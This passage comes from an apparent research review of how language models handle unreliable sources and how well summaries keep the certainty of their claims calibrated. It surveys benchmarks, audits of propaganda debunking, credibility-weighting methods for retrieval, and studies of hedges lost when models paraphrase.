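2. **Resolving contradictions.** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures. The model should give the reliable one's.
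3. **Active filtering.** The model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, each with a fact that the other lacks. It should leave out the unreliable document's fact.

The table shows percentage error rates averaged over 4chan, fan fiction and the unattributed documents. All the models except GPT-4o are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

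| Model | Ignoring dubious sources | Resolving contradictions | Active filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | over 99 | 17 | 31 |
| o4-mini | 97 | 3 | 31 |
| o3 | over 99 | 6 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 7 | 10 |

Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do much better on all three tasks. Their figures clearly support this for contradictions, but on the other tasks the advantage is inconsistent and mostly limited to Gemini. In the first task, o3 and o4-mini repeated almost everything they were given, and o3 put unreliable facts into its summaries more often than GPT-4o did. Larger models in the Gemma and Llama families were also not consistently better than smaller ones.

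Most importantly, all the models could say which sources were better when asked, but they didn't consistently act on it. In one summary task, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source and that it should use the document only if another source supported it. No other source did, but its draft still mentioned grants for local resilience projects, which appeared only in the story, and its final summary named the invented grant programme.

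The first task is harsh because any answer other than "I don't know" counts as an error. That seems to include answers like "a story on a fan-fiction site puts the budget at $9.5 billion", which is accurate and shows the reader how little to trust the figure. With advocacy writing, an attributed answer like this would often be the most useful.

Advocacy is also much less obviously unreliable than fan fiction. The closest source in the test is probably Reddit, which Ahdritz and Kleiman class as potentially trustworthy, and which misled models more often. When a Reddit post contradicted a reliable source, GPT-4o failed to give the right figure 26 to 34 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 17 per cent for 4chan and the unattributed documents. In summaries, the four models in the table used the Reddit fact 57 to 87 per cent of the time. This is a more debatable error, because nothing contradicted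 the fact and forum users are sometimes right.

Real news articles gave similar results. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired 413 Reuters stories, mainly from 2016 and 2017, with stories on the same topics from sites marked as unreliable, then inserted a trivial contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 29 per cent, against 20 per cent on the invented documents, and Gemini's was 24 per cent against 9. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the similar writing styles made the sources harder to tell apart, in which case a polished campaign report would also be hard to tell from a reliable source. Most of Gemini's errors on the news stories were refusals to choose. When asked to explain one, it replied that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, though it had answered "I don't know".

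All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones, so the error rates are probably out of date. However, models still seem to rely on sources they can recognise as unreliable. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (June 2026) reports over a million trials with six models from four families. In one set-up, four people in a group discussion disagree, and one supports a minority view with an impossibly narrow confidence interval (the range in which the true value probably lies). The models reliably detected fabricated statistics when examining them alone but treated them as valid when combining several sources. They endorsed the source even when their own reasoning had flagged the fabrication. Likewise, a model asked only about sentence 2 might explain that nobody can confirm a figure for 2030, but still write "the IEA has confirmed" when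 summarising ten pages.

### How much a source's name matters

*Whose Facts Win?*, published in January 2026, measured how far the name of a source can move a model's answer. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, two tables about the same invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. Each model answered once with no sources and once with the tables attributed to invented government agencies, newspapers, individuals or social media users. The measure was

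preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the first table's answer. Subtracting the second term removes any liking the model already had for one of the values. The researchers used 7,440 pairs and showed each in both orders.

Overall, the models ranked governments above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

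Repetition could reverse this ranking. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's, and the average preference moved by 30 points. It moved by 34 points when two different users each supplied a copy, but by only 6 when a single copy was attributed to both users. The models evidently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. A search that returns the same press release from five campaign sites gives a model this kind of input, even though the extra copies add no evidence.

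Telling the models to disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Finetuning a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and prompting it to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent, while keeping at least 72.5 per cent of the model's original preference between sources. Removing duplicates first would be simpler but would miss reworded copies, as it does in training.

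Two further results fit those of Ahdritz and Kleiman. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model asked directly which source was more credible chose the one it had not favoured in practice. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10 per cent of the probability with no sources named, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so these results may not hold for reasoning models.

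*Brand-as-Memory*, from July 2026, compared how a news outlet's name and the quality of an article's evidence affect whether a model rates the source as credible. The researchers made screenshots of articles, changed only the masthead, and measured the odds that a model would answer "yes" when asked if this was a credible, trustworthy news source. They also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, one citing named people and public records and the other relying on anonymous sources and sensational wording.

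In the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the masthead had about 1.8 times as much influence as the evidence. The sensational version had roughly an 83 per cent chance of a "yes" under a well-regarded masthead, while the well-sourced version had about 27 per cent under a tabloid's. When the model was asked whether the article cited specific sources, its answers depended almost entirely on the content, so it hadn't missed the evidence. Across seven models, the masthead outweighed the evidence in five, a bare web address did so in four, and the author's name did so in none.

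Part of this effect is reasonable. The question was about the news source, and an outlet's record is good evidence about that. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet also reduced the masthead's advantage by 89 per cent, so developers can reduce the effect. But the default works poorly for opinion columns, where a campaigner writes under a respected newspaper's masthead. Einarsson and colleagues saw this problem in Iceland with Vísir, a mainstream news site that 61 per cent of the public rates as politically independent. Every Vísir page that reviewers flagged as untrustworthy was an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public.

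### Whether a good record carries over

A source's past accuracy should count for more than its name. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a 20-week log of river forecasts by two people in an invented village. One had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models then rated from 0 to 100 how likely various claims were to be true, given that one forecaster or the other had endorsed them.

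All six models used the log, scoring a new river forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points higher when it came from the better forecaster. Five models also scored that forecaster's natural explanations of other local events 18.2 to 30.3 points higher, such as the suggestion that a summer fever came from goat pens. For matching explanations that involved spirits, the advantage was at most 5.8 points. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit for the forecasts, the advantage on natural explanations fell by roughly 5 to 18 points, although the record was the same.

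It is hard to say how much a good record on one subject should raise trust on another. Someone who predicts river levels well may be careful in general, but that is weak evidence that they are right about the cause of a fever. In some cases, a model gave the forecaster nearly as much credit on the fever as on river levels. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, and hardly used the forecaster's record beyond river forecasts. The IEA's record on solar power shows the risk of extending trust this way, since it was good on existing capacity but poor on growth.

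Guan's other two studies suggest that models' credibility ratings also depend on whether the speaker suits the subject. In earlier research, people in 24 countries found vague New Age statements more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader. The gap was 0.64 points on a seven-point scale in Guan's sample. Guan tested each model with and without a human participant's profile, and ten of the 12 combinations favoured the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, ten favoured the physicist. Each version had only two statements, so the result may depend on their wording.

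In the second study, on expert ignorance, people lost 0.61 points of confidence in religious beliefs and 1.13 in scientific ones when a trusted expert called the mechanism behind the belief "a mystery". Models playing the same people lost at most 0.25 points on religion and between 1.01 and 1.58 on science. If models are this sensitive to vocabulary and subject, writing a campaigner's forecast like an engineering report might make it more credible to them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

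These experiments used invented sources, except for the news brands. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures whether models change their answers more for high-quality sources than for low-quality ones.

### Forecasting from news

Lu and Zhang's study is the closest to sentence 3 because they asked models for the probability of events that hadn't happened yet. They took 500 questions from forecasting platforms that had since been settled, and let small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) search news from before each forecast date. Only 15 per cent of the events happened.

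The average forecast rose from 0.20 with no articles to 0.46 with three to five. Part of that rise could come from differences between widely covered and little-covered questions. But on the full set of questions, one model's average also rose, from 0.33 without retrieval to 0.49 with it. News mostly covers things that might happen, and reporters rarely write that a deal is still not close. A model that treats each article as further support will therefore overestimate the likelihood of most events.

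When the researchers attributed the same articles to major news agencies, obscure sites or the most common outlets in the collection, the average effect on the forecasts differed by no more than 0.003. This seems to conflict with *Whose Facts Win?*, in which publisher labels clearly changed models' answers. One possible reason is that those models saw two short tables that disagreed and could choose between them only by source. The forecasting system first condensed its articles into bullet points, which may have left out the publisher's name or made it seem unimportant beside the content.

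The models were also badly wrong on some questions where accurate reporting pointed towards an event that didn't happen. Lu and Zhang suggest that the models treat any evidence on the topic as strong evidence. Removing every false article would not fix this. These models are small, though, and the best current ones may be much better at discounting news.

### Known propaganda

Chatbots have done much better with falsehoods that somebody has already exposed. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that NPR ran in July with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They chose 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them. For each, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.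 They put all 30 questions to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and to four search engines.

An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. NPR then compared how often each tool failed to challenge the falsehood at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

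Some answers included appropriate caution but put it too late. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Sources aligned with the states concerned appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, which suggests that the sources it retrieved affected its performance. A Google spokesperson objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use.

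Other audits found similar problems. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24 per cent of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53 per cent of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer. A year earlier, The Decoder reported on a NewsGuard audit in which leading chatbots repeated falsehoods in 35 per cent of cases, up from 18 per cent in 2024. Over the same year, the chatbots gained live web search and their refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero. The audits tested different claims, so the 2026 figures suggest an improvement but don't prove one.

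### Why debunked falsehoods are easier than forecasts

NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every narrative in the test. A chatbot with web access could therefore succeed by finding a page debunking the claim and recognising that it was about the same claim. That is useful, but it takes much less judgement than weighing a campaigner's forecast.

The existence of a fact-check is also strong evidence. If a widely shared story about a bombed monastery is false, somebody will probably publish a correction, and if it is true, a serious outlet is unlikely to publish one. Sentence 3 is a forecast about bills in 2030, so nobody in 2026 could publish a correction based on the actual bills, whether the forecast is right or wrong. The lack of a debunking is therefore almost no evidence about the 40 per cent figure. At most, a model can find a rival forecast or a criticism of the method, which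 it then has to weigh against the original forecast.

The five sentences differ a good deal in how easily a model could check them. It could correct "has confirmed" in sentence 2 by finding the IEA's own wording, much as it would correct propaganda, but it has nothing comparable to look up for sentence 4.

NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a digital persuasion researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This probably applies to a forecast about bills in one county, because the campaign against the data centre may have produced most of the writing on the subject.

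Chatbots appear to do much worse on a broader set of political questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 per cent of the time. Nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error. The 90 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with NPR's, because an accurate answer could still fail for bias. But it suggests that chatbots' success with known falsehoods is a poor guide to how they handle contested subjects.

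### Ranking pages by the reliability of their source

If models don't reliably act on source quality, developers can have other software do some of the work before the model writes its answer. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiplied each page's similarity score by a weight for its type of source:

score = sim(q, d) × weight

The researchers set the weights by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.90 for governments down to 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for machine-written text. On 120 health documents and ten queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of deliberately misleading ones fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two of the queries. The experiment measured which documents were retrieved, so it doesn't show that answers became more accurate.

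Suppose the campaign group's page has a similarity of 0.90 and the regulator's table of tariffs has 0.60. If the system classes the page as an organisation's report, the page scores 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 and still ranks above the table, which scores 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. If the system classes the page as a blog, its score falls to 0.45 and the table ranks first. The ranking depends on a label that somebody has to assign, and the "organisation" label covers both research institutes and lobby groups.

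Giving each type of source a fixed weight takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but it ignores the kind of claim being made. It would have ranked the IEA's solar forecasts above Greenpeace's, and given a government's prediction about its own policy nearly as much weight as a peer-reviewed measurement.

### Estimating credibility from agreement

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, avoid hand-set weights by scoring each document on how closely it agrees with the others. They imagine a "true" document that lies near most of the retrieved ones. Let a_i be the expected squared distance between document i's embedding and the true one, and d_ij the expected squared distance between documents i and j. If the documents' errors are independent, d_ij = a_i + a_j. With three documents, this gives three equations, and solving them gives

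a_i = ½ (d_ij + d_ik − d_jk)

A document's credibility score is 1 / a_i. The system can pass these scores to the model as labels such as "low" or "high", or use them to adjust the model's attention to each document.

With labels, the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose from 60.3 to 63.5 per cent on one set of questions and from 43.0 to 50.0 per cent on another. But Gemma 7B's accuracy on the second set fell from 26.6 to 22.6 per cent.

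Advocacy campaigns break the assumption of independence. Suppose a search returns two campaign pages based on the same press release, 0.2 apart, and a regulator's page that is 1.0 from each. Each campaign page then has a = ½ (0.2 + 1.0 − 1.0) = 0.1 and a credibility of 10. The regulator's page has a = ½ (1.0 + 1.0 − 0.2) = 0.9 and a credibility of about 1.1. Because the campaign pages are so similar, each scores about nine times as high as the only independent source. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, but they think this is rare. That may be true for trivia, but it is much less likely to be true for a local dispute in which one side does most of the publishing.

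A more recent method, *ReliableRAG* (2026), has a model score each document's credibility from 0 to 10, then selects chains of reasoning by their confidence scores. This looks promising given Ahdritz and Kleiman's results, because models are better at judging sources than at acting on those judgements, and here the software applies some of the judgements for them. However, a single score for a whole document would still apply equally to sentences 1 and 4.

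### Curated collections

A developer can also restrict retrieval to pages that people have approved. In the Icelandic comparison, reviewers judged that 91.5 per cent of open-web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5 per cent of answers from the curated collection. When the collection covered a question, its answers were about as accurate as the web's (89 against 85 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance), and reviewers considered more of them publishable with minor edits (87 against 72 per cent).

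Web answers with a source flagged as poor addressed the question about as often as those without one, and reviewers found no significant difference in how well the answers read. A developer who checks only whether answers are fluent and on topic would therefore miss much of the problem.

Besides narrowing coverage, curation requires someone to keep the collection current. Einarsson and colleagues also worry about the editorial power that an approved list gives its maintainer, especially if that is a public body. Users would also find it hard to see what the list left out. The researchers suggest adding the approved articles to the sources that a web search can draw on, which keeps the wider coverage and gives the model better sources to cite where they exist. They also want reviewers to judge the balance of each answer as a whole, because sources that are each acceptable can all argue for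 the same side.

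## What a calibrated summary looks like, and where models fall short

After a model finds good pages, it still has to put their claims into its own words. When an advocate overstates a claim, a summary that faithfully repeats it can mislead the reader.

### Three levels of certainty

Any claim in a summary involves three levels of certainty, each a number from 0 to 1:

- s, the certainty that the article expresses
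- j, the certainty that the evidence justifies
- m, the certainty that the summary conveys

The fidelity error, |m − s|, is the distance between the summary and the article, and the calibration error, |m − j|, is the distance between the summary and the evidence.

The constructed article states flatly that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, so s = 1.0. The invented probabilities in the earlier worked example put the chance of roughly that amount at 50 per cent, so j = 0.5.

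| Wording of the summary | m | Fidelity error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| They will use 1,000 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| They will probably use about 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| There is an even chance that they will use about 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

No other wording of this kind does better, because |m − s| + |m − j| is always at least |s − j|. The two errors here add up to at least 0.5, and both can be zero only when s = j. This makes careful scientific papers easier to summarise. Their authors have already tried to match their words to the evidence, so a summary that copies their certainty is usually well calibrated too.

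Attributing a forecast to its source changes the claim made in the summary. "The campaign group says that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours" is a claim about what the group said, which anyone can confirm by reading the article. It leaves open how much electricity data centres will actually use in 2030.

That is enough for a reader who treats a campaigner's word as weak evidence. But a reader who takes the claim on trust might end up 90 per cent sure of it, 40 percentage points more than the evidence justifies and nearly as bad as if the summary had left out the group. BBC research cited in the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, as do almost half of those under 35. Trusting a summary is different from trusting the campaigner it quotes, but a hurried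 reader may not separate the two.

To get both errors to zero, the model has to state s and j separately, as in "The group says that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours, but the evidence suggests about an even chance of that." This takes more words, and the model needs at least a rough estimate of j.

The value of s can also depend on which part of a document the model reads. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had one of OpenAI's open models rate the abstract, discussion and conclusion of about 14,000 journal articles on how strongly each stated the main result. In six of the eight journals, the discussion was the most cautious section. In the other two, the humanities and social science journals, the sections were about equally confident. All the journals came from one publisher, and only one model rated the articles.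 Still, a search system that gives the model only the opening of a campaigner's report could easily miss a more careful paragraph further down.

### A poor and a good summary

Suppose, as before, that the constructed article is on a campaign group's website, and a user asks for a summary in December 2026.

| Sentence | Poor summary | Good summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. | Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which matches the IEA's figure. |
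| 2 | The IEA has confirmed that they will use 1,000 in 2030. | The group says that the IEA has confirmed 1,000 for 2030. In fact, the IEA projected in November 2026 that they could use about 1,000 under policies that governments have firmly developed. |
| 3 | Household bills will rise by 40 per cent. | The group predicts that household bills in its region will rise by 40 per cent, but gives no date, method or source. |
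| 4 | Energy executives expect blackouts. | It says that executives have privately called blackouts "priced in", but it names none of them, so readers cannot check this. |
| 5 | New connections need to stop. | It calls on Parliament to halt new connections now. |

The two versions of sentence 1 hardly differ. The good summary keeps "about" and has no other hedge. It also avoids "the group claims", which would cast doubt on a figure the IEA publishes too.

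The poor summary of sentence 2 has a fidelity error of zero but repeats a falsehood about the IEA. The good one restores the condition and gives the date of the projection, so someone reading the summary in 2028 can tell how old the projection is.

The good version of sentence 3 lists what is missing instead of giving a probability. It also keeps the words "in its region". The poor summary omits them, which implies that everyone's bills will rise.

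For sentence 4, the poor summary uses one possible meaning of "priced in", drops the word "privately" and states the resulting claim as fact. The good summary keeps the original phrase and replaces "admit" with the neutral "called".

The good summary reports sentence 5 as the group's demand to Parliament, but the poor one presents it as the model's own opinion about what needs to happen.

The good summary has 99 words, about twice as many as the article. A model with less room can leave out whole claims and keep the qualifications on the rest:

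> A campaign group wants Parliament to halt new connections for data centres. It predicts that household bills in its region will rise by 40 per cent, but gives no date or source.

This summary is 32 words long, shorter than the poor one. It leaves out the electricity figures, which are easy to find elsewhere, and a rumour that nobody can check.

### Summaries that claim more than their sources

Researchers usually measure fidelity, because they have the source text but seldom know what the evidence justifies. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewritten text sounds more or less certain than the original (the sign of m − s). Five models paraphrased 397 one-sentence scientific findings and rewrote them as news. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. Another model then judged which version of each sentence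 sounded more certain.

Averaged over the four tasks, the models changed the certainty of 30 to 49 per cent of sentences. They did so most often when rewriting findings as news, at 44 to 75 per cent. By the same measure, people writing news about these findings changed the certainty 24 per cent of the time, but the comparison is rough because they had other aims and more context. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models were not reliably better. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 per cent of them, and GPT-5.4 changed 46 per cent.

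Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse for the medical sentences. When Claude Haiku 4.5 kept paraphrasing its own output, it had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of them after one round and 40 per cent after five. For the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A system that summarises each page it retrieves and then writes an answer from the summaries goes through at least two rounds.

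*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) found an even stronger tendency to overstate certainty in clinical notes. The study marked 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia" in 1,200 documents, then had three models summarise the documents for another clinician or rewrite them for patients. When a condition still appeared in the output, the models kept its original level of certainty only 34 to 46 per cent of the time. They presented it as definite 38 to 45 per cent of the time and added doubt about 2 per cent of the time. About a third of the marked phrases were plain negatives such as "no evidence of", so these figures don't measure lost hedges alone. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three models, picked the right level of certainty for 78 per cent of a sample of phrases. As with unreliable sources in the SMeL Test, the model could often identify the problem when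 asked but didn't correct for it when writing.

A claim can also grow by covering more people or a longer period, even if it keeps all its hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for conclusions that were broad in at least one of three ways:

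1. The conclusion covers a whole category of people or things, with no number or quantity attached, as in "parental warmth is protective".
2. It is in the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people in the study.
3. It recommends an action.

In one trial, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as effective and safe for these patients, without mentioning the doses or the 26 weeks.

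Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. The difference was significant for six of the ten models, but not for the three Claude models or GPT-3.5. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Because this is a ratio of odds, the difference in the share of summaries with broad conclusions is smaller. If 40 per cent of the experts' summaries had one, 76 per cent of the models' summaries would, or about 1.9 times as many. The experts were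 also writing for other experts, and a university press office might have done worse.

Some of this broadening is harmless, since people often report findings in the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee measured broadening against the original text and did not judge whether the broader claims were true. The newest models they tested are from early 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but Belem and colleagues found a similar tendency in 2026 using a different measure.

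All three teams used fairly cautious sources, where s is probably close to j. Advocacy writing often starts with s at 1.0, which can't be inflated, so the main danger is that the model copies that certainty. Belem and colleagues found that most models lowered the certainty of 20 to 50 per cent of the most confident scientific findings, which means at least half stayed as confident or became more so. The models' stated agreement with a finding had almost no relation to how they changed its certainty, so when a model softens a campaigner's "will", disagreement with the forecast is probably not the reason.

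### Lost speakers

Attribution protects readers only if the summary keeps it. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 news articles, court filings and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok, and asked questions ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one statement that the documents didn't support. The rate was 40 per cent for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 per cent for NotebookLM, which links its statements to passages in the documents.

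The models rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they added their own descriptions of a document's purpose or audience, or presented someone's opinion as a general statement. For example, a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok, given at a hearing, was restated as fact. Sometimes a model wrote that something "is seen as" a threat without saying who saw it that way, which sounds cautious but gives the reader nothing to check. The percentages are rough because one person coded all the answers and the sample of 40 is small. Still, omitting the speaker matters a great deal when summarizing advocacy, because the speaker's name is often the reader's only clue that a claim is disputed.

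In the much larger EBU study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The main results come from 2,709 answers to 30 questions that all the broadcasters used. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of these answers, and at least a minor one in 81 per cent. Poor sourcing was the most common significant problem (31 per cent), followed by inaccuracy (20 per cent) and missing context (14 per cent). Gemini did much worse than the others, mainly because of its sourcing, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers.

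Only 6 per cent of answers had a significant problem with telling opinion from fact. One Copilot answer, drawing on an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra, presented as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Another presented the White House's account of how it had calculated tariffs as undisputed, although several economists had disputed it. A Gemini answer had the opposite problem. It listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported what critics said.

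The 6 per cent figure is encouraging, and the BBC's own figure fell from 12 to 3 per cent in about six months. But many of the 30 questions involved few opinions that the assistants could mishandle. When the journalists excluded sourcing problems, 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem of some other kind, compared with 40 per cent of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The rate for advocacy is probably closer to 40 per cent.

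The EBU's report is itself partly advocacy. Public broadcasters are worried about losing readers to AI assistants, and the report urges regulators to step in. The broadcasters' journalists also judged how assistants had used their own employers' work. But the broadcasters published their method and many of the answers, so readers can check many of the complaints.

### Answers that sound too sure

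The EBU's chapter on over-confidence gives examples and journalists' comments but no overall rate. Its only firm number is for refusals. The assistants refused to answer just 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent. A low refusal rate is not a fault when most of the questions have answers. The journalists complained that assistants filled gaps with explanation when they should have said that nobody knew.

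Two NASA astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station after setting out for an eight-day stay when the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini answered that they hadn't been, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, in its own voice, that Marine Le Pen's situation was a turning point in French politics, a judgement that a newspaper would normally credit to an analyst.

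The EBU cites OpenAI researchers who think that models guess because training and tests reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. A model that guesses would handle sentence 4 badly. If a user asks whether energy companies expect blackouts, the accurate answer is that a campaign group says so and has published no evidence. The model may instead give a fuller answer that explains why the companies expect them.

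### When models keep hedges or add them

Peters and Chin-Yee note that the conclusions that models broadened often still contained words such as "suggests" and "may". A program that only counted hedges would therefore have missed much of what they found.

Models in the study by Belem and colleagues usually raised certainty more often than they lowered it. GPT-5.4 did the opposite when it rewrote scientific findings as news, raising the certainty of 15 per cent and lowering that of 31 per cent. Llama 3.3 also lowered certainty more often than it raised it, but only on the radiology sentences. Because the direction varies by model and task, a developer has to test the particular combination.

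Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa found in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) that summaries removed some hedges and added others. They collected 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health, 64 of them false or misleading, and had a model judge each from either the full transcript or a shortened version. The summaries had fewer conversational hedges than the full transcripts, such as the Japanese for "maybe" and "kind of", but more formal ones, such as "it is considered that". They also had fewer words expressing certainty and more technical and institutional terms.

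The model mistook only one of the 64 bad videos for a sound one when given full transcripts, but 32 when given summaries. Wake and colleagues suggest that summarising made rambling, misleading talk look coherent and authoritative. Part of the gap arose because the model, when given full transcripts, called nearly every video fake, including six of the ten sound ones. With summaries, it got eight of those ten right. The summaries also came from a small, old model. Even so, the study is a warning for systems that judge retrieved pages from summaries, because a campaigner's loose style may be one of the clues that summarising removes.

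### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee found that instructing the model not to introduce any inaccuracies backfired, roughly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves had one.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
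| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this.

More specific instructions work better. Du and colleagues told models to use only the source, add no new diagnoses and keep uncertain statements uncertain. The share of conditions that kept their original level of certainty rose from 43–46 to 56–63 per cent in summaries for clinicians, and from 34–39 to 43–48 per cent in versions for patients. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty. Together, these three instructions cut changes in certainty from 64 to 42 per cent when models rewrote findings as news. Only the third removed the bias towards greater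 certainty, leaving errors about equally common in both directions.

Evidence conflicts on whether it helps to lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 led to more changes in certainty than their usual setting of 1. The two teams used different models and measured different things, so a developer can't assume that a low temperature will help.

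All these instructions are meant to keep the summary faithful to the source. A model told to "preserve the certainty" would therefore keep the word "will" in sentence 3. For advocacy, a developer would have to ask the model to name the author, report the author's certainty, and then assess the evidence separately, which none of these studies tried.

### Scoring certainty

To improve any of this, developers need a way to score it, such as a checklist. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a model write 30 questions about whether a summary is faithful to its source, then had a model answer each on a scale from 1 to 10. A small program, trained on examples that people had labelled, turned the answers into a verdict. Six of the questions concern certainty, including whether the summary leaves out hedges such as "may", whether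 it presents a tentative claim as definite, and whether it still credits claims to the people who made them.

With Qwen3-235B, the method scored 74.9 per cent on news summaries in eight languages, compared with 70.1 per cent when the model gave a verdict directly. Each score is the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. The scores cover faithfulness as a whole, so they don't show how well the six certainty questions work alone.

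All six questions test whether the summary matches its source, and none tests whether the evidence supports the claims. The poor summary of sentence 2 would pass because it is as certain as the article. The good summary might fail the question about claims the source doesn't support, because the IEA's real projection isn't in the article. Training a model to do well on this checklist would push it towards the poor summary. One fix is to score sentence 2 against the IEA's report, but that wouldn't work for sentence 3, which has no better source.

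Another method is to turn words into probabilities. A scorer might count "likely" as 0.7 and "about as likely as not" as 0.5, then calculate |m − j| directly. But readers disagree about what such words mean. In Tetlock's example, "distinct possibility" meant anything from about 20 to 80 per cent to different people. If j is 0.5, the phrase has a calibration error of zero for a reader in the middle of that range and 0.3 for a reader at either end. Writing the number next to the word largely avoids this problem.

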